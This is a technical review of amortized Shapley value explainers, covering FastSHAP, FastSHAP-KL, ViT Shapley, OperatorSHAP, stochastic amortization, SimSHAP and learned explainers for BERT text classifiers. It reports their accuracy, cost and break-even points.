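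FastSHAP's image results rely on an indirect test. An explanation ranks the patches from most to least important. To draw an exclusion curve, the evaluator hides the patches in that order, a few at a time, and plots the classifier's accuracy. If the ranking is good, accuracy falls quickly and the area under the curve is small. An inclusion curve starts with every patch hidden and reveals them in the same order, so with a good ranking accuracy rises quickly and the area is large.

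An ordinary classifier might fail on half-hidden images, so the evaluation uses a model trained on randomly masked ones. Training a new model on each method's masked images would also work, but that model could identify a bird from a bird-shaped hole. Covert and colleagues ran into this problem when they retrained the classifier on masked images and several rival methods beat theirs on exclusion. Their method led again for small numbers of deleted patches when they also removed the classifier's information about where each patch had been.

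These curves test only the order of the patches, not the sizes of their Shapley values, and they are an imperfect guide even to the order. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) gives the example of two features that together determine the label but predict it poorly on their own, and a third that almost determines it alone. The third is the best single feature, but the first two are the best pair. No ranking can satisfy both, so no method can be best at every point on the curve.

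FastSHAP had the best exclusion score on both datasets, but KernelSHAP run on the surrogate beat it on inclusion, clearly on CIFAR-10 and narrowly on Imagenette. Both methods use the same surrogate to estimate the same Shapley values, so their curves would match if both were accurate. The split result means at least one was noticeably inaccurate, but we can't tell which from the curves.

### When training pays for itself

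On CIFAR-10, FastSHAP took 693.57 minutes to train and then 0.04 minutes to explain 1,000 images. KernelSHAP needed no training but took 453.69 minutes per 1,000 images, or about 27 seconds each. The break-even point is the training time divided by the time saved per image:

$$\frac{693.57}{(453.69 - 0.04)/1000} \approx 1{,}530 \text{ images}$$

On Imagenette, training took only 146.49 minutes and KernelSHAP took 1,089.50 minutes per 1,000 images, so the break-even point is about 135 images.

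It isn't entirely clear whether FastSHAP's training times include the surrogate, because the paper describes them as covering the "surrogate and/or explainer". The paper also lists training times of 362.03 and 73.22 minutes for KernelSHAP with the surrogate, where only the surrogate needs training. FastSHAP's times are about twice as long, which suggests that they cover both the surrogate and the explainer. If they cover only the explainer, the break-even points rise to about 2,330 and 200 images. Someone who would train the surrogate anyway needs to count only the explainer's training time. Subtracting the surrogate's time leaves 331.54 minutes on CIFAR-10 and a break-even point of about 730 images, if each KernelSHAP explanation takes as long as before.

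*Don't be fooled* reports a second set of timings, for three medical classifiers. If its training figures are accurate, FastSHAP's total time, including training, matches KernelSHAP's after about 830 heart recordings, 1,410 retinal photographs or 4,650 hospital discharge summaries. All of these comparisons measure only time and don't require the two methods to be equally accurate. FastSHAP also has to be retrained whenever the classifier changes.

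### Label leakage

FastSHAP produces a separate map for each class, so someone has to choose which one to look at, and that choice can distort what the explanation conveys. People usually keep only the top-scoring features, which are the ones that favour the chosen class, and leave out the evidence against it. The selected features can then reveal which class was chosen rather than how strongly the input supports it. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath call this label leakage.

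One example is a model that gives a patient a 55% chance of being readmitted to hospital. The patient's discharge summary includes the phrase "denies chest pain". An explanation for the readmission class gives "denies" a low score because the word lowers the predicted risk. If that word is left out, the remaining text describes a patient with chest pain, and the chance of readmission might appear to be 80%.

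To prove that leakage is possible, they construct a case with two features. The first, $x_1$, is a random number between 0 and 1, and the second is always 0.5. The label is 1 with probability $(x_1 + 0.5)/2$. The explanation shows $x_1$ if it supports the true label and otherwise shows the constant. Suppose $x_1 = 0.2$, so label 1 has a probability of 0.35. If the label is 0, the explanation shows $x_1$, which gives label 0 its correct probability of 0.65. If the label is 1, it shows the constant, which gives label 1 a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.35. The one feature shown therefore predicts the label as well as both features together, and sometimes better, because the choice of which feature to show depends on the true label.

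An explanation computed from the input alone can't do this on average, because processing an input can't add information about its label. Explaining the predicted class instead of the true one therefore stops the leak of the true label, but it can still make the prediction look too certain for some inputs. In another constructed case, the predicted class has a probability of 1 when the first feature is 1 and the second is 0, and 0.5 otherwise. For an input where both features are 1, showing only the first raises the apparent probability from 0.5 to 0.75.

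The Shapley values are still correct. "Denies" does lower the predicted chance of readmission, and it has a negative score in the full list of signed values. The problem arises when a person or an evaluation metric uses only the highest values. *Don't be fooled* also accepts that class-specific explanations are useful when the class is the same for every input, as when a chemist wants to know which parts of molecules help inhibit a bacterium.

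The proposed remedy, FastSHAP-KL, changes the value function. Instead of the probability of one class, a coalition's value is the negative KL divergence between the surrogate's class probabilities for the full input and those for the visible part:

$$v_x(S) = -\sum_{c=1}^{K} q_c(x)\,\log\frac{q_c(x)}{q_c(x_S)}$$

The full input has a value of zero, and a coalition scores close to zero if it yields nearly the same class probabilities as the full input. In the readmission example, hiding "denies" changes the probabilities from (0.55, 0.45) to (0.80, 0.20), a divergence of 0.16. Adding the word back therefore contributes +0.16, whereas in the game for the readmission class it contributes −0.25. The word ranks as important here because it makes the prediction more accurate, even though it counts against readmission.

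The explainer also outputs one map instead of one per class, and the rest of FastSHAP stays the same. For the retinal classifier, which grades eye disease on five levels, the output shrinks from 17 × 17 × 5 to 17 × 17 × 1. With a single map, however, a high score no longer indicates which class a patch favours.

When the researchers explained the true class, the top features chosen by many class-specific methods predicted the label better than the complete input did, on all three medical datasets. FastSHAP-KL's top features mostly did not, though they did slightly better than the complete input on the retinal photographs. That must be estimation error, because leakage is impossible for FastSHAP-KL on average. The class-specific methods beat the complete input by a larger margin, so estimation error alone probably doesn't explain their results.

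The results were mixed for explanations of the predicted class. The scores below are areas under the inclusion curve, based on the log probability of the true label, so higher (closer to zero) is better.

| Data | FastSHAP | FastSHAP-KL | Best of all methods tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart recordings | −0.088 | −0.075 | −0.068 |
| Retinal photographs | −1.851 | −1.400 | −1.400 |
| Discharge summaries | −0.627 | −0.634 | −0.614 |

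FastSHAP-KL was much better on the retinal photographs and slightly worse on the text. The KL version also scored better on CIFAR-10 (−1.008 against −1.461), in a check that used slow sampling instead of learned explainers. The metric measures how well the whole distribution is preserved, so it suits FastSHAP-KL's aim better than FastSHAP's. The scores are good evidence about which patches convey the classifier's uncertainty, but they can't show which method better explains a single class.

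### Vision transformers

The ResNet results did not show how close FastSHAP's maps are to the true Shapley values. Covert and colleagues partly addressed this question with ViT Shapley, a version of FastSHAP for vision transformers. These networks divide an image into patches, typically in a 14 × 14 grid, and treat each patch as a token. In self-attention layers, each token's representation becomes a weighted mixture of information from all the tokens.

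Setting a patch's attention weight to zero in every layer makes the output independent of that patch, so the patch doesn't have to be covered with a grey square. Without extra training, the classifier's predictions held up when less than a quarter of the patches were missing but got worse beyond that. The surrogate is therefore a copy of the classifier fine-tuned on masked images.

The explainer is another vision transformer. It starts from the surrogate's weights and adds an attention block and three further layers on top. It outputs one number per patch per class, so it still needs a fixed list of classes. For a dataset of pet photographs with 37 breeds, it outputs 7,252 numbers. Unlike the ResNet version, ViT Shapley enforces efficiency during training.

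The researchers compared it with methods based on attention, gradients and removing patches. The curves below show the probability of the true class instead of accuracy, for Imagenette and MURA, a collection of bone X-rays.

| Method | Imagenette, inclusion | Imagenette, exclusion | MURA, inclusion | MURA, exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Shapley | 0.985 | 0.691 | 0.971 | 0.307 |
| Best other method | 0.977 | 0.779 | 0.957 | 0.537 |
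| Random order | 0.951 | 0.951 | 0.849 | 0.847 |

ViT Shapley had the best score in every column, though inclusion is a weak test on Imagenette, where revealing patches at random scores 0.951. Exclusion separates the methods better. ViT Shapley's maps also differ appropriately between classes. For the nine classes that an Imagenette photograph doesn't belong to, its average inclusion score was 0.093, against 0.023 for the next best method. Label leakage is possible in the main comparison because it uses the true class. Leakage doesn't matter for finding patches that favour a class, but a high score in this comparison isn't evidence that the top patches convey the right level of confidence.

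The more informative test used the 100 images for which KernelSHAP ran to convergence. ViT Shapley's values correlated with the converged ones at nearly 0.8 for the true class and nearly 0.7 for the other classes, which is useful but far from exact. The converged values also gave better curves, with an exclusion score of 0.589 against ViT Shapley's 0.691, so the remaining error makes the explanations worse in practice.

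However, sampling does much worse with the same amount of compute. KernelSHAP needed about 120,000 model evaluations to match one pass of the explainer, or 40,000 with paired coalitions. On tabular data, the paired version needed at most 1,000. Learned explainers therefore have a bigger advantage over sampling on images, even though their explanations are less accurate than on tabular data.

Training the explainer took about 19 hours for Imagenette and 60 for MURA, and each explanation then takes about 10 milliseconds. The convergence runs processed roughly 10,000 evaluations a minute, so paired sampling would take about four minutes per image to match the explainer. At that rate, paired sampling for about 285 images would take as long as the 19 hours of training, which excludes the time to fine-tune the surrogate.

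### OperatorSHAP

*OperatorSHAP* (Stiller, Czaja et al., 2026) removes FastSHAP's need for a fixed number of players. It explains neural operators, which are networks that approximate physical simulations such as air flow around a cylinder. Each input to these networks is a set of measurements at points in space, and the number and positions of the points can vary between inputs.

OperatorSHAP's explainer is a neural operator. It outputs a density over the whole region rather than a fixed-length list, and adding up the density over any part of the region gives that part's contribution. Training uses FastSHAP's loss with the efficiency correction, on grids of different sizes. Each explanation is for the prediction at one location, which the explainer receives as part of its input, so one network can explain any output location without separate weights for each. The ResNet, by contrast, has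 a fixed list of classes. However, the possible locations all lie in the same small region of space, and training samples them evenly.

On simulated shallow water, OperatorSHAP's median correlation with a high-budget reference was 0.996 with 64 grid points and 0.923 with 1,024. On the larger grid, KernelSHAP reached 0.136 when limited to about two evaluations per point. Integrated gradients, which needs less computation and follows the model's slopes from a baseline to the input, reached 0.898 on that grid and matched or beat OperatorSHAP on some other problems. OperatorSHAP still works when the output is a yes-or-no decision, whereas integrated gradients fails because the slope is zero almost everywhere.

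Training saves model evaluations only after 11,000 to 370,000 explanations, depending on the equation and the rival method. The image experiments suggest a far lower threshold, though they measure minutes instead of model evaluations. Stiller and colleagues concede that "few people outside the industry will need that many explanations" of a model that stays the same. They think the method is mainly useful to companies that monitor a deployed model continuously or attach an explanation to every prediction. A researcher who retrains a model every week and inspects a few dozen outputs would do better with a slow estimator, even though FastSHAP needs far fewer explanations to make up for its training time.

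## Training explainers on cheap, noisy Shapley estimates

FastSHAP uses a special loss so that nobody has to compute Shapley values for the training data. A simpler option is to estimate those values very roughly and fit the explainer to the estimates by ordinary regression. Earlier explainers trained by regression used exact or high-quality values as labels, which take a great deal of computation to produce. Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Amortization*, showed that cheap labels also work, provided their errors average out to zero. The method has two stages:

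1. For each training input, run a standard estimator such as KernelSHAP on a small number of coalitions and store the result.
2. Train a network to predict the stored results from the inputs, minimising the squared error.

Only the first stage runs the original model.

### Scatter around the right answer and the wrong one

In the loan example, missed payments have a true Shapley value of 0.4. Suppose the training data contain four nearly identical applicants, whose rough estimates for missed payments are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. A smooth network gives nearly identical inputs nearly identical outputs, so it can't match all four estimates. Predicting their mean for all four applicants minimizes the average squared error, and that mean is 0.4, the true value. Four real estimates would rarely average to exactly the true value, but the mean gets closer to it as the number of similar applicants grows.

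Another estimator might give 0.48, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.52. These labels have low variance and a mean squared error of about 0.01 instead of 0.05. But this estimator has a bias of 0.1, so the network learns 0.5, and more labels from the same estimator won't correct the error. The first estimator has high variance but no bias.

To state this in general, write $\phi(x)$ for the true Shapley values of an input, $\tilde\phi(x)$ for its noisy label and $g(x;\theta)$ for the explainer's output. The true loss and the noisy loss are

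$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{true}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(x;\theta) - \phi(x)\rVert^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{noisy}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(x;\theta) - \tilde\phi(x)\rVert^2$$

Let $\bar\phi(x)$ be the average label that the estimator would give for $x$ over many runs. The labels' squared bias is $B = \mathbb{E}\lVert \phi(x) - \bar\phi(x)\rVert^2$ and their variance is $N = \mathbb{E}\lVert \tilde\phi(x) - \bar\phi(x)\rVert^2$. Covert and colleagues prove that

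$$\Bigl(\sqrt{\mathcal{L}_{\text{noisy}} - N} - \sqrt{B}\Bigr)^2 \;\le\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{true}} \;\le\; \Bigl(\sqrt{\mathcal{L}_{\text{noisy}} - N} + \sqrt{B}\Bigr)^2$$

The proof starts with a single input, where the expected squared distance from the output to a random label is the squared distance to the average label plus the label's variance. Subtracting $N$ leaves the squared distance from the output to the average label, and $\sqrt{B}$ is the distance from the average label to the truth. By the triangle inequality, the distance from the output to the truth lies between the difference and the sum of the other two distances. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality extends this to the average over all inputs.

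If the estimates are unbiased, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{true}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{noisy}} - N$, so the noise only adds a constant to the loss and doesn't change which network is best. If they are biased, a network that reaches the lowest possible noisy loss still has a true loss of $B$.

The biased labels above have $B = 0.01$ and $N = 0.00025$. Outputs of 0.4 and 0.6 are equally far from 0.5, so both have a noisy loss of 0.01025, even though 0.4 is correct and 0.6 has a squared error of 0.04. For that noisy loss, the bound allows any squared error from 0 to 0.04.

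### What variance costs

Variance slows training down. Covert and colleagues prove this for a linear model trained by stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each labelled example. After $T$ steps, the expected excess of the noisy loss over its minimum is at most a constant times

$$\frac{N_q + c}{T + 1}$$

where $N_q$ is the label variance, with inputs of large magnitude counting for more, and $c$ doesn't depend on the noise. If the noise term dominates, labels with twice the variance need about twice as many steps for the same guarantee. Halving the variance of a typical estimator takes about twice as many coalitions. In this simple setting, then, it matters little whether extra computation goes into better labels or more of them, until the labels are good enough for $c$ to dominate. After that, more labels help more. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, and Covert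 and colleagues leave the best split between label quality and quantity as an open question.

A large network can also memorise the noise in its labels. To prevent this, Covert and colleagues keep the version of the network with the lowest error on held-out inputs, whose labels come from the same estimator with the same number of samples. Noise in those labels adds roughly the same amount to every version's error, so the comparison remains fair. But if the estimator is biased, the held-out labels share the bias and this check can't detect it. Finding the bias requires running a reliable estimator for much longer on at least a few inputs.

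### Which estimators qualify

Permutation sampling qualifies because it is unbiased. KernelSHAP also qualifies, because its bias shrinks as the number of coalitions grows and was already negligible in Covert and Lee's tests.

SGD-Shapley is unsuitable for this kind of training because its estimates are biased. It uses the same least squares problem as KernelSHAP, but instead of solving it in one go, it improves an initial guess by gradient descent as it samples coalitions. If it stops early, the estimate is still biased towards the starting point, and averaging repeated runs doesn't remove that bias. Chen and colleagues note that SGD-Shapley eventually converges to the right values, but they found its bias high compared with other estimators.

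Covert and colleagues used all three to label images for the same explainer. With KernelSHAP and permutation sampling, the explainer's predictions were more accurate than the labels it had learned from, as measured by squared error, two kinds of correlation and how often the signs were right. With SGD-Shapley, the predictions were worse than the labels on all four measures, even though its labels often had the lowest squared error of the three. Covert and colleagues had tuned SGD-Shapley in several ways, so poor settings probably don't explain this.

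Bias alone can't make predictions worse than their labels. The labels' squared error is $B + N$, and a network that learned the average label perfectly would have an error of only $B$. Any error beyond $B$ must come from imperfect fitting. SGD-Shapley's labels probably contained so little random noise that averaging it out removed less error than the network's imperfect fit added.

### Results on images

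The main experiment used Imagenette, with a vision transformer as the classifier and 196 image patches as the players. Covert and colleagues fine-tuned the classifier on randomly masked images so that it could supply the coalition values without a separate surrogate. The explainer started from the classifier's weights and had a few extra layers, much as in ViT Shapley. They computed one KernelSHAP estimate for each of the 9,469 training images, using 512 coalitions, fewer than three per patch. For ground truth, they ran KernelSHAP with a million coalitions on 100 images.

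The explainer's squared error was about the same as KernelSHAP's with 20,000 coalitions, roughly 40 times as many as each label used. Its error fell with more accurate labels, and across the label budgets tested, the explainer matched KernelSHAP with 10,000 to 40,000 coalitions.

Training the explainer takes roughly as much computation as 7.5 million classifier runs. The training labels take 4.8 million runs and the validation labels another million. Each pass over the training data uses the equivalent of 3.65 runs per image, so 50 passes add about 1.7 million. If a separate estimate of the same quality takes 20,000 runs per image, the explainer uses less computation overall after about 380 images. This comparison leaves out fine-tuning the classifier on masked images, which KernelSHAP would need as well.

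The method can be worthwhile even when the goal is only to explain a fixed set of images. Covert and colleagues compared it with KernelSHAP, using the same computation per image for both. KernelSHAP used 2,440 coalitions per image, the default in its standard software for this many patches. The explainer's labels used 2,257, and the computation saved went to 50 passes of training. The explainer had lower error for datasets of every size from 250 to about 10,000 images, and its advantage was larger on larger datasets. So anyone who already has rough Shapley values for a few hundred images can improve them by fitting a network to them, with less than a tenth more computation. For most training set sizes, the explainer also beat KernelSHAP on images it hadn't been trained on.

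An experiment on data valuation tested much noisier labels. In data valuation, the players are training examples and a coalition's value is the accuracy of a model trained on it, so every evaluation requires training a model. The label for each of 50,000 CIFAR-10 images was the average of just five sampled marginal contributions, each the change in accuracy when the image is added to a random training set. These labels had a correlation of 0.58 with the converged values, while the predictions of a network trained on them had a correlation of 0.81. With 1,000 images, the network's squared error was already much lower than the labels', but its correlation exceeded theirs only with 5,000 or more.

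Regression worked less well for Banzhaf values, which average a player's marginal contributions with equal weight on every coalition. Most coalitions contain about half the patches, and adding another patch often changes little. Most images therefore have tiny Banzhaf values, while a few have large ones that dominate the squared error. The explainer had a lower squared error than its labels but ranked the patches less accurately. Rescaling every label to the same length improved the ranking but introduced some bias. Shapley values vary less in scale between images, partly because efficiency fixes their total at $v(D) - v(\varnothing)$, but the same problem could arise if that total varied greatly between inputs.

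### Why FastSHAP does about as well

Covert and colleagues also trained the same architecture with FastSHAP's loss for 100 passes and compared it with explainers trained on permutation-sampling labels at five budgets. For the same total computation, including training, the two methods had similar errors, and both were far more accurate than KernelSHAP estimates computed separately for each input. FastSHAP was slightly better at the largest budget. The researchers report no repeated runs, so this small difference could be due to chance.

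The algebra of the two losses helps explain the similarity. If $e_i$ is the explainer's error for player $i$, a derivation by Zhang and colleagues implies that FastSHAP's loss is a constant plus

$$\frac{d-1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} e_i^2 \;+\; b\,\Bigl(\sum_{i=1}^{d} e_i\Bigr)^2$$

where $b$ depends only on the number of players. FastSHAP's efficiency correction makes the errors sum to zero, so the second term disappears and the first is proportional to the ordinary squared error. On average over the sampled coalitions, FastSHAP with its correction therefore minimises the same quantity as regression on unbiased labels. The methods differ in how noisy their training steps are.

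Covert and colleagues suggest that FastSHAP's loss may work less well with many features, because the guarantee linking it to the squared error weakens. For explainers that satisfy efficiency, however, the weaker guarantee reflects only a change of scale. The excess loss is the squared error divided by 3 with three features and by about 12 with 196, and a different learning rate can compensate for this change.

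### SimSHAP

Zhang and colleagues independently proposed a very similar method, SimSHAP. It also fits the explainer to noisy, unbiased estimates by squared error, but draws new coalitions and computes new estimates at every training step. From a single sampled coalition $S$, the estimate for player $i$ is

$$\tilde\phi_i = \frac{v(D)-v(\varnothing)}{d} + \begin{cases}\gamma\,(d-|S|)\,v(S) & \text{if } i \in S\\ -\gamma\,|S|\,v(S) & \text{if } i \notin S\end{cases}$$

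where $\gamma = \sum_{k=1}^{d-1} \frac{1}{k(d-k)}$, which equals 1 for three players. In the loan example, each of the six intermediate coalitions is equally likely, and they give these labels:

| Sampled coalition | Missed payments | Existing debt | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 1.2 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| {2} | −0.1 | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| {3} | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| {1, 2} | 1.0 | 1.0 | −1.4 |
| {1, 3} | 0.7 | −0.8 | 0.7 |
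| {2, 3} | −0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |

The labels average to exactly the right values, even though each one is far off. Each row also sums to 0.6, as efficiency requires, so SimSHAP learns the right total from its labels and doesn't use FastSHAP's correction, which means its outputs satisfy efficiency only approximately. In practice, SimSHAP averages over 64 coalitions per tabular input and eight per image, and pairs each coalition with its complement.

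On the census, news and bankruptcy tables, SimSHAP was about as accurate as FastSHAP and trained faster, taking 1 to 8 minutes rather than 2 to 16. On CIFAR-10, it took 324 minutes to train, compared with 98 for FastSHAP. Its inclusion score was almost the same (0.757 vs. 0.748), but its exclusion score was clearly better (−0.302 vs. −0.133, where lower is better). Both scores depend only on how the image regions are ranked.

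Zhang and colleagues also tested small training sets of iris flower measurements. The average distance from the reference values was 0.577 with five flowers, 0.070 with 45 and 0.033 with all 120. They attribute the poor results on small sets to the network learning the noise. That may be part of the reason, but SimSHAP's labels change at every step, so the noise for any one flower should largely average out over a long training run. Five flowers may be too few to learn from, even with perfect labels.

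### Online and offline training

FastSHAP and SimSHAP train online, running the original model or its surrogate on new coalitions throughout training. Stochastic amortization trains offline, on estimates computed beforehand. In the image experiments, training offline didn't reduce the computation needed to reach a given accuracy in a single training run, but it saves computation when someone retrains the explainer. Trying five learning rates with FastSHAP takes five times as many model runs as trying one, while offline training reuses the same stored estimates.

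Offline training also doesn't need the original model in memory, and the labelling can run in parallel on other machines. This matters most when each model run takes a lot of compute. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used offline training for a vision-language model, with 512 stored coalitions per example.

Stored labels have disadvantages too. Their errors are the same on every pass, so the network can memorise them more easily than errors that keep changing. The labels also go out of date if the original model or the removal rule changes. It is also hard to predict how many coalitions each label needs for the explainer to reach a given accuracy, and Covert and colleagues warn that training may fail if the labels are noisy enough. If labels from permutation sampling prove too noisy, one can run more shuffles and average the results with the stored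 estimates.

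## Text classifiers: long text in, a few fixed labels out

Text can cause two problems for a learned explainer. Input text varies in length, whereas FastSHAP's explainer for tables needs the same number of columns every time, and generated text has no fixed list of candidate answers. Explaining a text classifier involves only the first problem. A restaurant review may run to 20 tokens or 400, but a sentiment classifier always chooses between "positive" and "negative".

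*Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification* (Yang, Yin and colleagues, 2023) presents a learned explainer for this setting. The two classifiers being explained are versions of BERT, a language model that turns each token into a vector describing it in context. One labels Yelp reviews as positive or negative. The other was trained on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, and decides whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

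### Rankings that change with the random seed

The researchers first checked how reliable the standard estimators are on text. They treated tokens as the players and hid a token by replacing it with the padding token, a fixed baseline that normally fills unused space. They ran each estimator with five random seeds on 500 texts from each dataset and compared the resulting token rankings. The table reports Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, and the overlap, which is the number of tokens that two runs share in their top five.

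| Estimator | Yelp: correlation | Yelp: overlap | Yelp: seconds per text | MNLI: correlation | MNLI: overlap | MNLI: seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 25 coalitions | 0.04 | 0.43 | 1.9 | 0.06 | 0.97 | 0.3 |
| KernelSHAP, 200 | 0.16 | 1.09 | 3.5 | 0.24 | 1.79 | 2.0 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 | 0.37 | 2.45 | 33.4 | 0.52 | 3.19 | 20.4 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 | 0.63 | 3.73 | 123.3 | 0.76 | 4.08 | 89.5 |
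| Permutation sampling, 25 orders | 0.84 | 3.41 | 183.7 | 0.75 | 3.54 | 128.1 |

Two runs of KernelSHAP on the same review, each with the common budget of 200 coalitions, agree on about one of their top five tokens. The true Shapley values are the same in both runs, so the disagreement is all sampling error. Permutation sampling looks far better for its budget of 25 orders, but on a 150-token review those orders take 3,751 model evaluations. It is the most stable method only on Yelp, and only for the full ranking of tokens. KernelSHAP with 8,000 coalitions has a higher top-five overlap on both datasets and takes less time.

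Rankings become less stable as texts get longer, and the decline is already clear at 20 tokens. A simple explanation is that every extra token adds another unknown to KernelSHAP's regression, while the number of coalitions stays the same. Yang and colleagues instead suggest that the classifier often reacts to whole phrases, and that random coalitions are less likely to contain any particular phrase when the text has more phrases. This doesn't quite explain the effect of length, because a coalition of half the tokens includes a given pair of words about a quarter of the time, whether the text has 20 tokens or 200.

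The squared differences between runs fit this explanation. On Yelp they averaged almost zero with 25 coalitions, 0.82 with 200 and 0.03 with 2,000. With fewer coalitions than tokens, many solutions fit the data perfectly, and a solver that picks the smallest one returns values close to zero in every run. Least squares is most erratic when there are about as many equations as unknowns, which is probably the case for many reviews at 200 coalitions. A small squared difference between runs therefore does not show that the ranking is reliable.

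Some recent work still uses few evaluations per text. *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (2026) measures how similar explanations are for texts with the same label. It uses KernelSHAP with 100 evaluations per text, on BERT-type classifiers and texts of up to 128 tokens. With so few evaluations, some of the dissimilarity it finds may be sampling noise.

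### One score per token

Yang and colleagues trained their explainer by ordinary regression on stored estimates, which works because the estimates' random errors average out across similar inputs. These estimates came from permutation sampling with 25 orders. For MNLI, they took 9,815 explanations from *Thermostat* (2021), a public collection that took more than 10,000 GPU hours to compute. For Yelp, they computed 25,000 themselves. They used 80% of each set for training.

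The explainer is another copy of BERT. It reads the text, produces a vector $e_i$ for each token $i$, and converts each vector into a score with the same linear layer:

$$g_i = w^\top e_i + b$$

Here $w$ and $b$ are learned weights that all positions share. Training adjusts them, along with BERT's weights, to minimise the squared error between the scores and the stored estimates for the label the classifier predicted. Because BERT's vectors depend on the whole text, "amazing" can get a different score after "not" than after "truly".

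### Accuracy and speed

The researchers measured accuracy as the rank correlation with permutation sampling at 25 orders, on texts the explainer hadn't seen.

| Method | Yelp | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Learned explainer | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| FastSHAP | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| KernelSHAP, 200 coalitions | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Permutation sampling, 2 orders | 0.52 | 0.41 |
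| Permutation sampling, 3 orders | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Permutation sampling, 5 orders | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Permutation sampling, 25 orders, new seed | 0.84 | 0.75 |

The reference is noisy too, so even exact Shapley values would score only about 0.92 on Yelp and 0.87 on MNLI, by the usual correction for noise. The explainer is about as accurate as three random orders on Yelp and two on MNLI. On Yelp it beats KernelSHAP with 2,000 coalitions, although the paper's text describes the explainer as less accurate. The MNLI result may be weaker because the training set is smaller, as the researchers suggest. MNLI is probably also a harder task, since a word's effect depends on the other sentence, while a word like "delicious" has much the same effect in most reviews.

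The paper also reports a squared error of 0.0000045 for the explainer on Yelp, which can't be on the same scale as the other figures. Two permutation-sampling runs have an average squared difference of 0.0066, which implies that each has a variance of about 0.0033. A prediction made without knowledge of that noise must therefore have an average squared error of at least about 0.0033 against the reference. The rank correlations are safer to rely on.

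The explainer produces an explanation in less than 50 milliseconds. The advertised speed-up of up to 60 times is relative to KernelSHAP with 200 coalitions, which is much less accurate. Compared with KernelSHAP with 2,000 coalitions, the explainer is 400 to 600 times faster.

But computing the labels takes a long time. The researchers found that about 5,000 Yelp reviews were enough for good accuracy. At 183.7 seconds per review, labelling them takes about 255 hours on one A100 graphics card. Ignoring its own training time, the explainer saves time overall only after about 27,500 reviews compared with KernelSHAP using 2,000 coalitions, or about 270,000 compared with KernelSHAP using 200. Labels that take less time to compute might lower these numbers a lot, given how well regression on noisy estimates worked for images. Yang and colleagues leave this to future work.

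The trained explainer gives the same scores every time it runs on a text, but those scores depend on the random seed and the data used in training. Scores from two explainers trained on the same data with different seeds had a rank correlation of 0.76 on Yelp and 0.77 on MNLI. When the two were trained on different random tenths of the data, the correlations were only 0.40 and 0.45. The paper calls the explainer stable even with a tenth of the data. That seems generous, since 0.40 is close to the figure for KernelSHAP with 2,000 coalitions on Yelp.

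Running the classifier a few more times can improve an explanation. The researchers add the explainer's scores to the contributions from a few random orders, so the explainer counts as one extra order for ranking. With three real orders, this raised the correlation on Yelp from 0.60 to 0.69, as high as with five orders and no explainer.

They also tested the Yelp explainer on SST-2, a dataset of short sentences from film reviews, with the Yelp classifier still making the predictions. The correlation was about 0.50, compared with 0.46 for KernelSHAP with 100 coalitions, which took more than 90 times as long. Only the texts changed, so this doesn't show that an explainer can be reused for another classifier. Even for new texts, the researchers advise checking the explanations first.

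One test of usefulness was to hide the top-ranked 1% to 20% of tokens and measure the drop in the classifier's accuracy. Hiding the explainer's choices lowered accuracy more than hiding those of KernelSHAP with 200 coalitions, but less than hiding those of the slower estimators. Another test used explanations to help adapt the MNLI classifier to a different dataset. Accuracy was 68.0% with the explainer, 67.4% with KernelSHAP and 67.3% with the same score for every token, so the explanations made hardly any difference.

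### Finding the bad explanations

An average correlation hides large differences between texts. *Selective Explanations* reuses this explainer design on Yelp and on Toxigen, a dataset for detecting toxic text, with 2,000 training texts each and labels from 12 random orders. In one example, the classifier classified a pizza review as negative. A slow estimator attributed this to "not amazing", but the explainer missed that phrase and wrongly attributed it to "Better than".

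On Yelp, the average rank correlation was about 0.2, far below the 0.61 reported above. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the Yelp reference was KernelSHAP with about 8,000 coalitions. The smaller training set and noisier labels probably account for some of the gap too. Even so, the Yelp figure suggests that the better result may not hold with a smaller labelling budget.

The proposed remedy is a second small network that predicts the explainer's squared error for each text. Keeping only the half of the texts with the lowest predicted error reduced the average error from 0.11 to 0.07 on Yelp and from 0.032 to 0.007 on Toxigen. The other texts get a weighted average of the explainer's scores and a fresh estimate from sampling, which is slower. On Yelp, doing this for the worst 20% of texts raised the average rank correlation from 0.2 to more than 0.3, while most explanations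 still took a single pass.

### FastSHAP on BERT

FastSHAP did worse than KernelSHAP with 200 coalitions on both datasets. Yang and colleagues describe in an appendix how they adapted FastSHAP. It runs the classifier throughout training, so the classifier and the explainer both had to fit in the graphics card's memory, which left room for only one text at a time, with 32 coalitions. Training was unstable, and after a long search for workable settings they chose a very low learning rate and 30 passes over the data. Training then took three days on one A100 to converge. Yang's doctoral thesis, *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), repeats this account without new experiments.

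The loss is minimized by the exact Shapley values, however many coalitions each training step uses. The appendix is therefore wrong to argue that using 32 coalitions per text teaches the explainer to imitate the very inaccurate estimates KernelSHAP gives with 32 coalitions. FastSHAP also worked on tables with as few as 32 coalitions per row. Using few coalitions and one text at a time makes each training step noisier but doesn't change what the explainer learns in the long run. Adding up the gradients from several texts before each update would reduce the noise without using more memory, though each update would take longer.

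The two methods also used very different amounts of computation in this comparison. At the measured speed, labelling the 20,000 Yelp training reviews would take about 42 days on one A100, compared with three days for FastSHAP. In the image experiments, where Covert and colleagues matched the total computation, the two approaches had similar errors.

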